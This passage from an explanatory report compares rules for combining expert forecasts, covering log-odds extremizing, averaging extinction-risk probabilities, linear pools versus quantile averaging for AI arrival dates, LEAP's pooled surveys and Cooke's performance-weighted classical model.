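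Averaging probabilities can give a poor estimate when the people giving them have different information. Suppose a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, since a player who had it would have said 0%. The third player is therefore certain to win, but any ordinary average of the two estimates is 50%.

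Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming that each additional forecaster adds less new information than the one before. Under this assumption, the average does better than a forecaster chosen at random. According to Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), moving the average away from the prior by a constant factor gives a substantially better guarantee. The prior is what the forecasters would have estimated before seeing their own evidence. The best factor depends on the number of forecasters and approaches about 1.73 as that number grows.

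The theorem concerns estimates of a quantity. Its natural extension to probabilities uses logarithms of odds:

*L* = *b* + *d* × (*m* − *b*)

Here *m* is the average of the forecasters' log odds, *b* is the log odds of the prior, and *L* is the combined result. Ordinary extremizing is the special case where the prior is 50%, so *b* is zero.

For extinction, the prior determines whether extremizing raises or lowers the estimate. Extremizing the geometric mean of 1.0% by a factor of 1.5 gives 0.10% with a prior of 50%, but 3.2% with a prior of 0.1%. If the forecasters' evidence has made them more worried than they would otherwise have been, extremizing should raise the combined risk. The usual formula, which assumes a 50% prior, is hard to defend here because most people don't begin with a 50% chance of extinction and then find reasons to lower it.

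### Tests against known outcomes

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared the rules on real forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. It used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The extremized geometric mean of odds did best. Without extremizing, the geometric mean still beat the ordinary mean and the median, but some more complex methods beat it.

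The researchers chose the extremizing factor after seeing the outcomes, which makes the winning method look better than it would have if they had fixed the factor beforehand. Some factor other than 1 will improve almost any set of past forecasts, unless they were perfectly calibrated.

A smaller experiment found much less difference between the mean and the geometric mean of odds. In 1978 David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions, and the two rules did about equally well. The individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules seldom differ much.

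The largest comparison covers 899 yes-or-no Metaculus questions whose answers were known by around the end of 2021. The table gives Brier and logarithmic scores, and lower is better for both. In every row except the last, newer predictions have more weight.

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, moved away from a prior of 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
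| Geometric mean of odds, moved away from a prior of 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Mean, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| The same 36% forecast for every question | 0.230 | 0.652 |

The two methods that move away from a prior use Neyman and Roughgarden's factor. The one with a prior of 36% did best, but 36% is the share of these questions that turned out "yes", which nobody knew in advance. The version with a prior of 50% didn't use that information and still did as well as a factor fitted to the answers.

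The geometric mean of odds beat the ordinary mean by 0.022 on the logarithmic score, but the gap was only 0.005 when each used its best extremizing factor. Most of the geometric mean's advantage therefore seems to come from being more extreme, which helps when the forecasters have been too cautious. The weights mattered more than the choice of mean. Weighting all predictions equally worsened the geometric mean's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.130, a change more than twice as large as the difference in Brier score between the two means.

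Whether extremizing helps depends on the factor. In an earlier run on 847 of these questions, a factor of 2.5 improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.117 to 0.116, but worsened the logarithmic score from 0.371 to 0.387, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

The need for extremizing can also disappear. By Metaculus's measure, its users' combined forecasts were underconfident by 22% before 2020 and by 4% afterwards. The compiler repeatedly took the extremizing factor that had worked best on the previous 100 questions and applied it to the next ones. Over the latest 200 or so questions, the resulting forecast was practically indistinguishable from the plain geometric mean. The gaps between the unextremized rules had also narrowed. On a recent subset of 330 questions, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the mean 0.094.

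### Do these results apply to extinction?

The tests favor the geometric mean of odds as a default for questions like those on Metaculus. They provide much weaker support for using it to estimate the probability of extinction, mainly because they include few or no forecasts of the kind that make the averaging rules give different results for that question.

Predictions in the Metaculus data could only range from 1% to 99%, so answers of 0.01% or 0.1% were impossible. If the two lowest of the five forecasters had to answer 1% instead, the mean would rise only from 12.2% to 12.6%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise from 1.0% to 3.9%. The ratio between the two results would fall from about 12 to about 3. The tests therefore show which rule works better only in the range where the rules mostly agree.

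Telling small probabilities apart also takes many more questions. If one method gives each of 1,000 unlikely events a 1% probability and another gives each 0.1%, we would expect ten events under the first method and one under the second. That difference is enough to judge between them, but 50 questions would usually produce no events. The Brier score hardly helps, because the penalty for giving 1% to an event that doesn't happen is 0.0001.

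Forecasts of human extinction can't be used to test which averaging rule is most accurate. Anyone who scores a past forecast is alive, so the outcome is always "no" and the rule that gives the lowest probability always scores best. Forecasts of smaller AI accidents could eventually provide some evidence, but anyone using it to choose a rule would still have to assume that people misjudge extinction and accidents in the same way.

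Tang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* that a combined forecast designed to minimize a particular penalty need not be calibrated. Even if its average score is good, the events to which it gives 1% might happen 3% or 0.2% of the time. For a choice between 0.1% and 1%, this miscalibration could matter more than the average score.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, distinguish one-size-fits-all methods, such as simple averaging, from customized methods that need data on past performance. Fitting an extremizing factor also requires such data. None exists for forecasts of extinction, so using one to reduce the combined risk from 1.0% to 0.1% would rest on an unchecked assumption about how underconfident the forecasters are.

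### Estimates close to zero

Critics of the geometric mean object that a single forecaster can lower it almost without limit. Suppose a decision-maker can take a guaranteed benefit of 10 or a gamble that pays 500 if it succeeds. One expert gives success a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, so the gamble has an expected value of about 25 and is the better choice. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%, which reduces the expected value to about 5 and makes the guaranteed benefit the better choice.

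If the more pessimistic expert instead says 0.0000001%, the mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean falls to roughly 0.001%. The gamble would then look worse than the certain 10 even if its prize were 500,000. It seems unreasonable to reject such a prize when one of two experts thinks there is a 10% chance of winning it. If the second expert says exactly zero, the geometric mean is also zero, and no prize is large enough to justify the gamble. Similarly, a government using the geometric mean would ignore one adviser's 10% estimate of extinction risk if another adviser's estimate were 0%.

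Defenders of the geometric mean reply that a very low estimate can be informative. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10%, and an insider with access to the relevant facts gives it 0.1%. If the insider had said 0.01% instead, the combined estimate should be noticeably lower. The arithmetic mean would fall only from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%. Baccelli and Stewart even defend letting one person's zero make the combined probability zero. In their setting, a person who gives a state zero probability has evidence that rules it out, and giving it any probability in the pool would disregard that evidence.

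Whether the reply succeeds depends on where the low number came from. Someone who forecasts often and is scored logarithmically has good reason not to say 0.0001% lightly, since one mistake would ruin their record. A scientist may use a model to calculate a risk of one in a trillion and report it without allowing for the possibility that the model is wrong. Survey respondents lose nothing by entering zero. In the last two cases the number is more extreme than the evidence justifies, and the geometric mean gives it far too much influence. If a compiler can identify such answers, it is reasonable to leave them out and take the geometric mean of the rest. Otherwise the median is safer.

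The mean is exactly right when one of the estimates is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one. This can happen when the estimates come from models with incompatible assumptions. If one model is based on the assumption that AI systems will seek power and another on the assumption that they won't, a compiler who thinks the two assumptions equally likely should take the mean of the two risks. The geometric mean is more defensible when each forecaster has already considered the others' arguments and reported an overall judgment. Estimates of extinction risk often mix the two kinds. A compiler who can't tell them apart should give both the mean and the geometric mean for the five forecasters, 12% and 1% respectively, and shouldn't extremize either.

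Sometimes neither average suits the purpose. Suppose two experts put an institution's chance of failing in any given year at 10% and 0.1%, and a planner wants to know how long it will last. The mean rate of 5.05% gives an expected life of about 20 years. The geometric mean of the odds, which corresponds to a rate of 1.04%, gives about 96 years. But the experts' own estimates imply expected lives of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. The geometric mean comes closer to that figure than the ordinary mean does, but it is still far too low.

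The argument for always finding the single best probability first, whatever its later use, is that a rational person has only one probability for an event. This is defensible for the coming year, but the same probability is wrong for later years, because every year that the institution survives is evidence for the more optimistic expert. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of failure in the first year is 5.05%. After 10 years without failure, the chance for the following year falls to 2.7%, and after 30 years it is 0.5%.

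Averaging the experts' annual failure rates of 10% and 0.1% gives 5.05%, which compounds to a 40% chance of failure over a decade. The experts' own figures for the decade are 65% and 1%, which average 33%. The averaged rate also implies an expected wait of about 20 years before failure, while the experts' expected waits of 10 and 1,000 years average 505. To get both the 33% and the 505 years right, the compiler has to average the experts' whole distributions of possible failure dates instead of their annual rates.

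## How should several forecasts of a date be averaged, and how wide should the result be?

A compiler can average forecasters' cumulative curves in two ways. The linear pool averages their probabilities for each year. Quantile averaging takes the year in which each curve reaches a given probability and averages those years. On a graph with years along the bottom and probabilities up the side, the linear pool averages the curves vertically and quantile averaging averages them horizontally.

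If *Q*ᵢ(*p*) is the year in which forecaster *i*'s curve reaches probability *p*, and *w*ᵢ is that forecaster's weight, the quantile average is:

*Q*(*p*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*Q*ₙ(*p*)

The linear pool and the quantile average have the same mean, the weighted average of the forecasters' means, but their widths can differ greatly.

### Two forecasters, twenty years apart

Suppose R and S each forecast the date with a normal distribution (a bell curve), R's centred on 2030 and S's on 2050. Each distribution has a standard deviation of 3 years, so each forecaster puts about two-thirds of the probability within 3 years of the centre.

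| | R | S | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2030 | 2050 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Standard deviation | 3 years | 3 years | 10.4 years | 3 years |
| Interquartile range | 2028–2032 | 2048–2052 | 2030–2050 | 2038–2042 |
| Chance of arrival by 2035 | 95% | almost 0% | 48% | 5% |
| Chance of arrival from 2037 to 2043 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 68% |

The linear pool has two peaks, one at each forecaster's date, and almost no probability between them. Quantile averaging gives a single bell curve centred on 2040, a date that both R and S consider very unlikely. An agency that needs the chance of arrival by 2035 would get 48% from the linear pool and 5% from quantile averaging.

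The better answer depends on why R and S disagree. R may think that current methods are enough, while S thinks that AI still needs a discovery that will take decades. If one of them is right, the date will probably be near 2030 or near 2050, and the linear pool keeps both possibilities. But R and S may have used the same model with slightly different measurements, each with a random error. Then averaging partly cancels the errors, and 2040 is a sensible estimate.

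In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) recommend choosing a rule on these grounds when there are no outcomes to test it against. They study epidemic forecasting, where modellers often estimate what would happen under a policy that nobody then adopts exactly as described. Anyone compiling AI forecasts has a similar problem, because the outcome may come long after someone needs the range.

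### Five forecasters

The two rules also give different results for the five invented forecasters A to E, whose medians run from 2031 to 2070.

| Rule | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2033 | 2042 | 2064 | 31 years |
| Quantile averaging | 2037 | 2046 | 2062 | 25 years |
| Trimmed linear pool | 2034 | 2042 | 2059 | 25 years |
| Median | 2034 | 2042 | 2058 | 24 years |

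To form the trimmed pool, the compiler drops the highest and lowest probability for each year and averages the other three. This limits the influence of outliers and usually narrows the result. Dropping the middle forecasts instead would widen it. In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Taylor and Meng (2023) note from earlier work that the median gives the same curve whether it is taken over the probabilities for each year or over the years for each probability.

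Quantile averaging gives a later median than the linear pool because E's very late dates raise the average year. In the linear pool, E has a fifth of the weight, so E's forecast can't lower the probability for any year by more than 20 percentage points.

The result of quantile averaging also depends on whether the compiler averages the number of years until arrival or its logarithm. Counting from 2026, the five medians are 5, 10, 16, 24 and 44 years away. Their ordinary average is about 20 years, which gives 2046. Averaging the logarithms, which treats 20 years as being as far from 10 as 10 is from 5, gives about 15 years, or 2041. The linear pool is the same either way, because changing the scale doesn't change anyone's probability of arrival by a given year.

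Averaging quantiles can fail when a forecast allows for "never". If E thought there was a 30% chance that AI would never pass the test, E's curve would level off at 70% and have no 75% quantile. The compiler then couldn't average the five 75% quantiles, even though the other four forecasters gave dates. In the linear pool, E's 30% becomes a 6% chance of "never" for the group.

The linear pool needs more information, though, than quantile averaging, which uses only the stated quantiles. The pool's value of 25% for 2033 averages in 20% from C, 10% from D and 5% from E, and these have to come from fitted curves because they all lie below the lowest quantile those forecasters stated.

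### Splitting the width in two

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The variance of a linear pool is exactly the sum of the forecasters' average individual uncertainty and the disagreement between them.

To see why, imagine drawing a date *X* from the pool in two steps. First pick a forecaster at random, with a chance equal to that forecaster's weight, then draw a date from that person's distribution. If *μ*ᵢ is the forecaster's mean and *μ* is the pool's mean, the distance from the drawn date to the pool's mean has two parts:

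*X* − *μ* = (*X* − *μ*ᵢ) + (*μ*ᵢ − *μ*)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product averages zero, because each forecaster's dates lie above and below that forecaster's own mean by equal amounts on average. With *σ*ᵢ as forecaster *i*'s standard deviation, this leaves:

Variance of the pool = Σ *w*ᵢ*σ*ᵢ² + Σ *w*ᵢ(*μ*ᵢ − *μ*)²

The first sum is the forecasters' average variance, and the second measures how far their means lie from the group's mean. For R and S, the sums are 9 and 100. They add up to 109, whose square root is the 10.4 years in the table, and disagreement accounts for 92% of the total. If R and S were centred on 2037 and 2043 instead, each sum would be 9, and the pool would have a standard deviation of 4.2 years and only one peak.

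This split misses some kinds of disagreement. Suppose two people both centre their forecasts on 2040, one with a standard deviation of 3 years and the other with one of 15. The first is almost certain that AI will arrive by 2050, while the second gives that only a 75% chance. But their means are equal, so the formula puts disagreement at zero. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2025) shows that other measures of spread split in the same way. One of them measures disagreement by the squared gaps between each forecaster's cumulative curve and the pool's, so it would be above zero for these two people.

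Researchers can also break the variance down further to find out what people disagree about. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and concluded that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will progress.

### LEAP's pooled distributions

LEAP's researchers use the linear pool and publish the split. The 2025 report by Murphy and colleagues drew on 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Each survey had five or six forecasting questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy.

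The four groups have equal total weight, so an economist's answer counts for more on average than a policy specialist's. The weights also correct for who replied. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long been concerned about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues report that the weighting didn't change any result substantially.

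On most questions about quantities, panelists give a 25% quantile, a median and a 75% quantile. The scoring rule rewards honest answers by penalizing errors unequally. For the 25% quantile, an answer that turns out too high is penalized three times as heavily per unit of error as one that turns out too low. Panelists therefore do best by giving the value they believe the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. The penalties are reversed for the 75% quantile.

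To pool the forecasts, the researchers first fit a smooth curve to each person's quantiles. They use a beta distribution for quantities with both an upper and a lower limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for those with only one limit. Then they average the curves using the panel's weights, draw random values from the result and read off its quantiles. Murphy and colleagues caution that the tails may be less reliable, as with other fitted curves.

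In one question, forecasters estimated the percentage of US ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles will provide in 2030. The researchers put the figure for late 2024 at about 0.27%. The pooled distribution for 2030 has a median of 19.2% and an interquartile range from 6.9% to 46.2%. Individual forecasters' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of its variance, and disagreement among them accounts for 47%.

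For two other questions, the report gives all three of the ranges that a compiler might publish:

| Question | Pooled interquartile range | Middle half of experts' medians | Median of experts' 25% and 75% quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 7.3%–34.6% | 9%–30% | 9%–28% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 8.4%–53.8% | 10%–50% | 10%–43% |

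For work hours, the experts' disagreement and the typical expert's uncertainty cover almost the same range. The pooled range is wider because it includes both.

Across all questions that let panelists express uncertainty, forecasters' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%. The split varied by question and forecast year. For work hours, the share from forecasters' own uncertainty fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030, so disagreement grew faster than uncertainty. For drug sales, that share rose from 41% for 2027 to 48% for 2040.

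Murphy and colleagues describe a pooled distribution as the full range of outcomes predicted by the average expert. They don't claim it is the most accurate forecast one could make from the panel's answers, and they cite research showing that pooling well-calibrated forecasts this way produces a miscalibrated one.

### Why the linear pool can be too wide

The problem starts with an exact relationship between the forecasters' errors and the error of their average. If AI arrives in 2034, R has missed by 4 years and S by 16. Their squared errors are 16 and 256, which average 136. The averaged date of 2040 has missed by 6 years, for a squared error of 36. The difference is 100, which is exactly the disagreement between R and S. The same holds for any outcome:

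Average squared error of the forecasters = squared error of the averaged date + disagreement

The more the forecasters' mean dates differ, the more the averaged date improves on them. In the linear pool, this disagreement also adds to the variance, so the stated uncertainty grows along with the benefit of averaging.

Knüppel and Krüger, in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, calculate how much the linear pool overstates the uncertainty of the averaged date. They assume that each forecaster's stated variance equals, on average over many forecasts, that forecaster's mean squared error. If the forecasters' average variance is *V* and their expected disagreement is *D*, the averaged date has a mean squared error of *V* − *D*, while the linear pool has an expected variance of *V* + *D*, which is too large by 2*D*.

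A version of their example shows where the excess comes from. Suppose three independent influences move the arrival date away from 2040: hardware progress, software progress and unforeseeable events, with standard deviations of 8, 8 and 6 years. One forecaster knows how hardware will develop, and the other knows how software will. Each is uncertain about the remaining two influences, so each correctly states a variance of 64 + 36 = 100, or a standard deviation of 10 years.

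Their expected disagreement is 32, so the averaged date has a mean squared error of 100 − 32 = 68, or a typical error of about 8.2 years. But the linear pool's expected variance is 100 + 32 = 132, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 11.5 years. The linear pool is therefore more uncertain than either person alone, even though each knows something the other doesn't and combining their knowledge should reduce the uncertainty.

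Quantile averaging keeps the standard deviation at 10 years here, which is closer but still too wide. Knüppel and Krüger propose another correction, the centred linear pool. The compiler shifts each forecaster's distribution so that its mean matches the group's, then averages the probabilities as usual. This removes the disagreement term and halves the excess variance. The centred pool beat the ordinary one in their simulations and in tests on inflation forecasts.

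In the hardware and software example, the size of the disagreement also doesn't predict the error in the averaged date, which is the same on average whether the two forecasters are 2 years apart or 20. But if one forecaster is much better than the other and the compiler still weights them equally, a large gap suggests a larger error, because the worse forecast has moved the average far from the better one.

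### When the extra width is useful

Now suppose the two forecasters in the example are overconfident. The hardware expert forgets that software could bring surprises, the software expert makes the same mistake about hardware, and each states a standard deviation of only 6 years.

| | Each forecaster's standard deviation | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Typical error of the averaged date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
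| Well calibrated | 10 years | 11.5 years | 10 years | 8.2 years |
| Overconfident | 6 years | 8.2 years | 6 years | 8.2 years |

The linear pool is now exactly right, because the experts' disagreement makes up for the uncertainty each left out. Quantile averaging preserves their overconfidence. In general, the pool's variance is correct when the forecasters' mean squared error exceeds their stated variance by twice the expected disagreement. If they are more overconfident than that, even the linear pool is too narrow.

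Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that linear pooling tends to increase spread, and they suggest that this helps explain why it has worked well when the individual forecasts were too narrow. They also study an alternative, the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the pooled probabilities through an adjustable curve that can widen or narrow the result. Setting the adjustment requires data on past outcomes.

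R and S must be overconfident if they often disagree as much as they do here. Whatever the actual date, at least one of them will miss it by 10 years or more, which is over three times that person's standard deviation. The formula leads to the same conclusion. A squared error can't be negative, so *D* can't exceed *V* on average if the forecasters are well calibrated, but here *V* is 9 and *D* is 100.

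This gives a rough check on LEAP's experts before anyone knows the outcomes. The pooled forecast of AI-assisted work hours in 2030 has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, with 53% of the variance from uncertainty and 47% from disagreement. If the experts' own ranges were right, the mean squared error of their averaged forecast would be only 6% of the pool's variance (53% minus 47%), which is a typical error of about 5 percentage points. That would be remarkably accurate, given that the middle half of the experts' medians runs from 9% to 30%. With the overall split of 49% uncertainty and 51% disagreement, the mean squared error would have to be negative, which is impossible.

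More likely, many of the experts' ranges are too narrow. The check isn't conclusive, because Knüppel and Krüger's result concerns averages over many forecasts, while LEAP's first questions were few and closely related. The variances also depend partly on the fitted tails. But the split gives little reason to worry that LEAP's pooled ranges are much too wide.

Even a pool that is too wide can be a better forecast than those of its members. The continuous ranked probability score takes the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome for every possible date and adds these up, so it extends the Brier score to a whole curve. Krüger proves that, under this score and a family of related ones, the linear pool beats the average of its members by exactly the amount of their disagreement. For R and S, the penalties in years are:

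| Actual arrival | Average of R and S | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 or 2050 | 9.5 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| 2040 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 0.7 |

The pool scores about four years better than the average forecaster in every case. Quantile averaging does far better than the pool if the truth lies halfway between the two forecasts, and considerably worse if one forecaster is right. If 2030, 2040 and 2050 were the only possible dates, quantile averaging would have the better expected score only if 2040 had more than about a 46% chance, but R and S each give about 1% to the whole of 2037 to 2043.

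### What the tests have found

Neither rule has won consistently in practice. Taylor and Meng review comparisons from several fields:

| Type of forecast | More accurate rule |
|---|---|
| Surveys of professional economic forecasters | Quantile averaging |
| Quarterly economic growth and inflation, weighted by past scores | Quantile averaging |
| Electricity prices | Linear pool in two studies, quantile averaging in a third |
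| Wave height | About equal |
| Expert judgments from a variety of fields | Linear pool, by a clear margin |

The last row is probably the best guide to AI timelines. Professional economic forecasters predict the same few variables repeatedly and soon learn how they did, so they can correct ranges that are too narrow. People who forecast the arrival of AGI have had no such feedback. Roger Cooke and the other researchers who analysed the expert judgments warn against quantile averaging because it tends to understate uncertainty, though they accept that it is easier to use when forecasters have supplied only quantiles.

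Howerton and colleagues cite epidemic forecasting projects that averaged probabilities and others that averaged quantiles. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, a study of Covid death forecasts by Yu, Taylor and Meng, found that the better rule could differ between parts of the same curve. One might be more accurate for the central quantiles and the other for the extremes, with a gradual change between them. In that case, a compiler who used one rule for the whole curve would lose some accuracy.

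Findings like these have led to rules that lie between the linear pool and quantile averaging. Taylor and Meng propose angular averaging, in which the compiler averages along sloping lines instead of vertical or horizontal ones. For example, one downward-sloping line crosses R's curve at 75% in 2032 and S's curve at 9% in 2046. The midpoint, 42% in 2039, becomes one point on the combined curve, and many parallel lines produce the rest. For 2039, the linear pool gives 50% and quantile averaging gives 37%. A steeper line brings the result closer to the linear pool, and the mean stays the same at every angle.

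Yu and colleagues' method, radial averaging, lets the slope change along the curve. The lines spread out from one or more fixed points like the spokes of a wheel. The compiler could, for instance, average horizontally for the earliest dates and vertically for the latest. Depending on where the fixed points are, the combined curve can be narrower than with quantile averaging or wider than with the linear pool.

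These methods estimate the best angle or fixed points from earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known. There are plenty of these for weekly Covid deaths but none for the arrival of AGI. An angle borrowed from another subject wouldn't help much, because its effect depends on the units. A 45-degree line on a graph marked in years is a different line on one marked in months.

The linear pool is the better default for AI dates because many forecasters hold rival theories, their own ranges are probably too narrow, and some of them think the event may never happen. Quantile averaging is better for estimates that differ mainly because of random error, such as several runs of one model with slightly different inputs.

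Some publications give only the spread of the experts' medians and the typical expert's own range, which isn't enough to build a linear pool. Because variances add, a compiler can estimate the pool's width by squaring the two widths, adding them and taking the square root. For the five invented forecasters, 14 and 24 years combine to 28, compared with the pool's actual width of 31. For LEAP's work-hours question, 21 and 19 percentage points combine to 28, compared with 27. The estimate for drug sales is less accurate, at 52 points instead of 45, because the distributions are far from normal.

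## Should some sources count for more because of their record?

The rules for averaging probabilities and dates all allow unequal weights, so a compiler could give more weight to people who have been right before. This helps only if the record reliably shows who is better, and if the people who did better on past questions are also better at judging when AGI will arrive or how likely it is to cause extinction.

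### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, with no tendency to be early or late. One typically misses by 8 years and the other by 10. The weights that minimize the expected squared error are inversely proportional to the squares of those typical errors, so the better forecaster should get 100/(64 + 100), or 61%. A compiler who knew the typical errors and used these weights instead of equal ones would reduce the typical error of the averaged date only slightly, from 6.4 years to 6.2.

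In practice, the compiler has to estimate the typical errors from past questions. With ten questions of similar difficulty, the estimated weight will usually be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The averaged date then has a typical error of 6.5 years, which is worse than with equal weights. The compiler would need nearly 20 questions to do as well as equal weights.

| Typical errors of the two forecasters | Equal weights | Best weights | Weights estimated from 10 questions |
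|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 10 years | 6.4 years | 6.2 years | 6.5 years |
| 4 and 16 years | 8.2 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |

In the second row, one forecaster is so much better that even a rough estimate of the weights halves the error. Whether weighting helps therefore depends on how much the forecasters differ in accuracy and how many past questions they have answered. Weighting a larger group is harder because the compiler has to estimate more weights from the same few questions.

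### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method called the classical model in the 1980s. Analysts have used it to study volcanoes, nuclear safety, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical appendix, gives its formulas.

The analyst first asks the experts test questions from their field, usually about ten. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

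The calibration score compares these probabilities with what happened. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the shares of true answers that fell into the four intervals, the mismatch is:

*I* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)

An empty interval adds nothing to *I*. With *N* test questions, the analyst calculates 2*NI* and uses a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least that high by chance. This probability is the calibration score. A score near zero means that the expert's stated probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

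The information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the range that covers all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, and extends it a little at both ends. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than one spread evenly over that range. If an expert's 5% and 95% quantiles enclose the middle 40% of the range, with the median at the centre, the score is 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.20) + 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.30) = 0.55. Halving the distance between the quantiles raises the score to 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over all the test questions.

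An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Three invented experts, T, U and V, have each answered ten questions. T's ranges cover 40% of the background range, while U's and V's cover 20%.

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 80% |
| U | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |
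| V | 0, 2, 3, 5 | 0.0006 | 1.15 | 0.0007 | 0% |

U's information score is twice T's, but U's calibration score is about an eighth of T's, so T gets four times the weight. Calibration scores vary so much more than information scores that they largely determine the weights.

V gets no weight because the model also excludes experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs, combines the remaining experts in a linear pool each time, and keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information on the test questions. Even experts with good scores can therefore end up with no weight. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove only V, and one of 0.2 would remove everyone except T.

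With a cut-off, experts can maximize their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they believe. An analyst could instead search for the weights that give the combined estimate the best score. But those weights often don't reflect how well each expert did, and experts could try to influence them by misstating their beliefs.

### How much does the model gain?

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies carried out since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. The best expert's score in a study was usually at least 10,000 times the worst expert's, so weighting experts by their record looked promising.

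Cooke and colleagues first compared single-number predictions. The ordinary average of the experts' medians had an error 1.65 times as large as the median of a performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as the median of an equally weighted pool. They describe these results as error reductions of 65% and 46%, but the ratios correspond to reductions of 39% and 32%. Most of the improvement came from pooling whole distributions instead of averaging medians. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, even though this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

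One question shows why pooling helped. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both pools were close to 200.

For a fairer test, the researchers set the weights using 80% of each study's questions and scored the pool on the rest. They repeated this for every possible choice of that 80% (45 choices for a study with ten questions) and averaged the results. The performance-weighted pool had the higher product of calibration and information in 42 of the 49 studies, by a factor of 1.63 on average. The advantage was largest in studies with at least one very well-calibrated expert.

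But the performance-weighted pool was slightly worse calibrated than the equally weighted one, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54. It scored higher overall because its ranges were narrower. Cooke and colleagues consider the narrower ranges worth the lower calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only 0.5. Someone combining AI forecasts has more reason to hesitate, because forecasters' ranges are probably too narrow already, and narrowing them further could make the combined range misleading.

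The weights can also vary widely with the choice of test questions. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 test questions. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight under at least one choice, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues concede that their results validate the method but not any particular set of weights.

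Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences in experts' scores come mainly from chance, such as tiredness or the choice of questions, as critics have suggested. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times, which removed any lasting difference between the experts. The real panel's average calibration score exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies. If the critics were right, that should have happened in only two or three. The researchers estimate that chance could account for the differences in about one study in five.

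This is good evidence that experts differ. Cooke and colleagues also argue that equal weights therefore can't be as good as performance weights, but that doesn't follow. The forecasters with typical errors of 8 and 10 years differ in accuracy, yet equal weights still beat weights estimated from ten questions.

Weighting also can't correct a surprise that all the experts share. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) measures surprise by where each true answer fell in each expert's distribution. In the ice-sheet study, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in this measure, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. On one question, almost every expert's distribution was much too low. The figure for experts understates how much they differ, though, because an expert who is often far too high and equally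 often far too low has the same average as a well-calibrated one.

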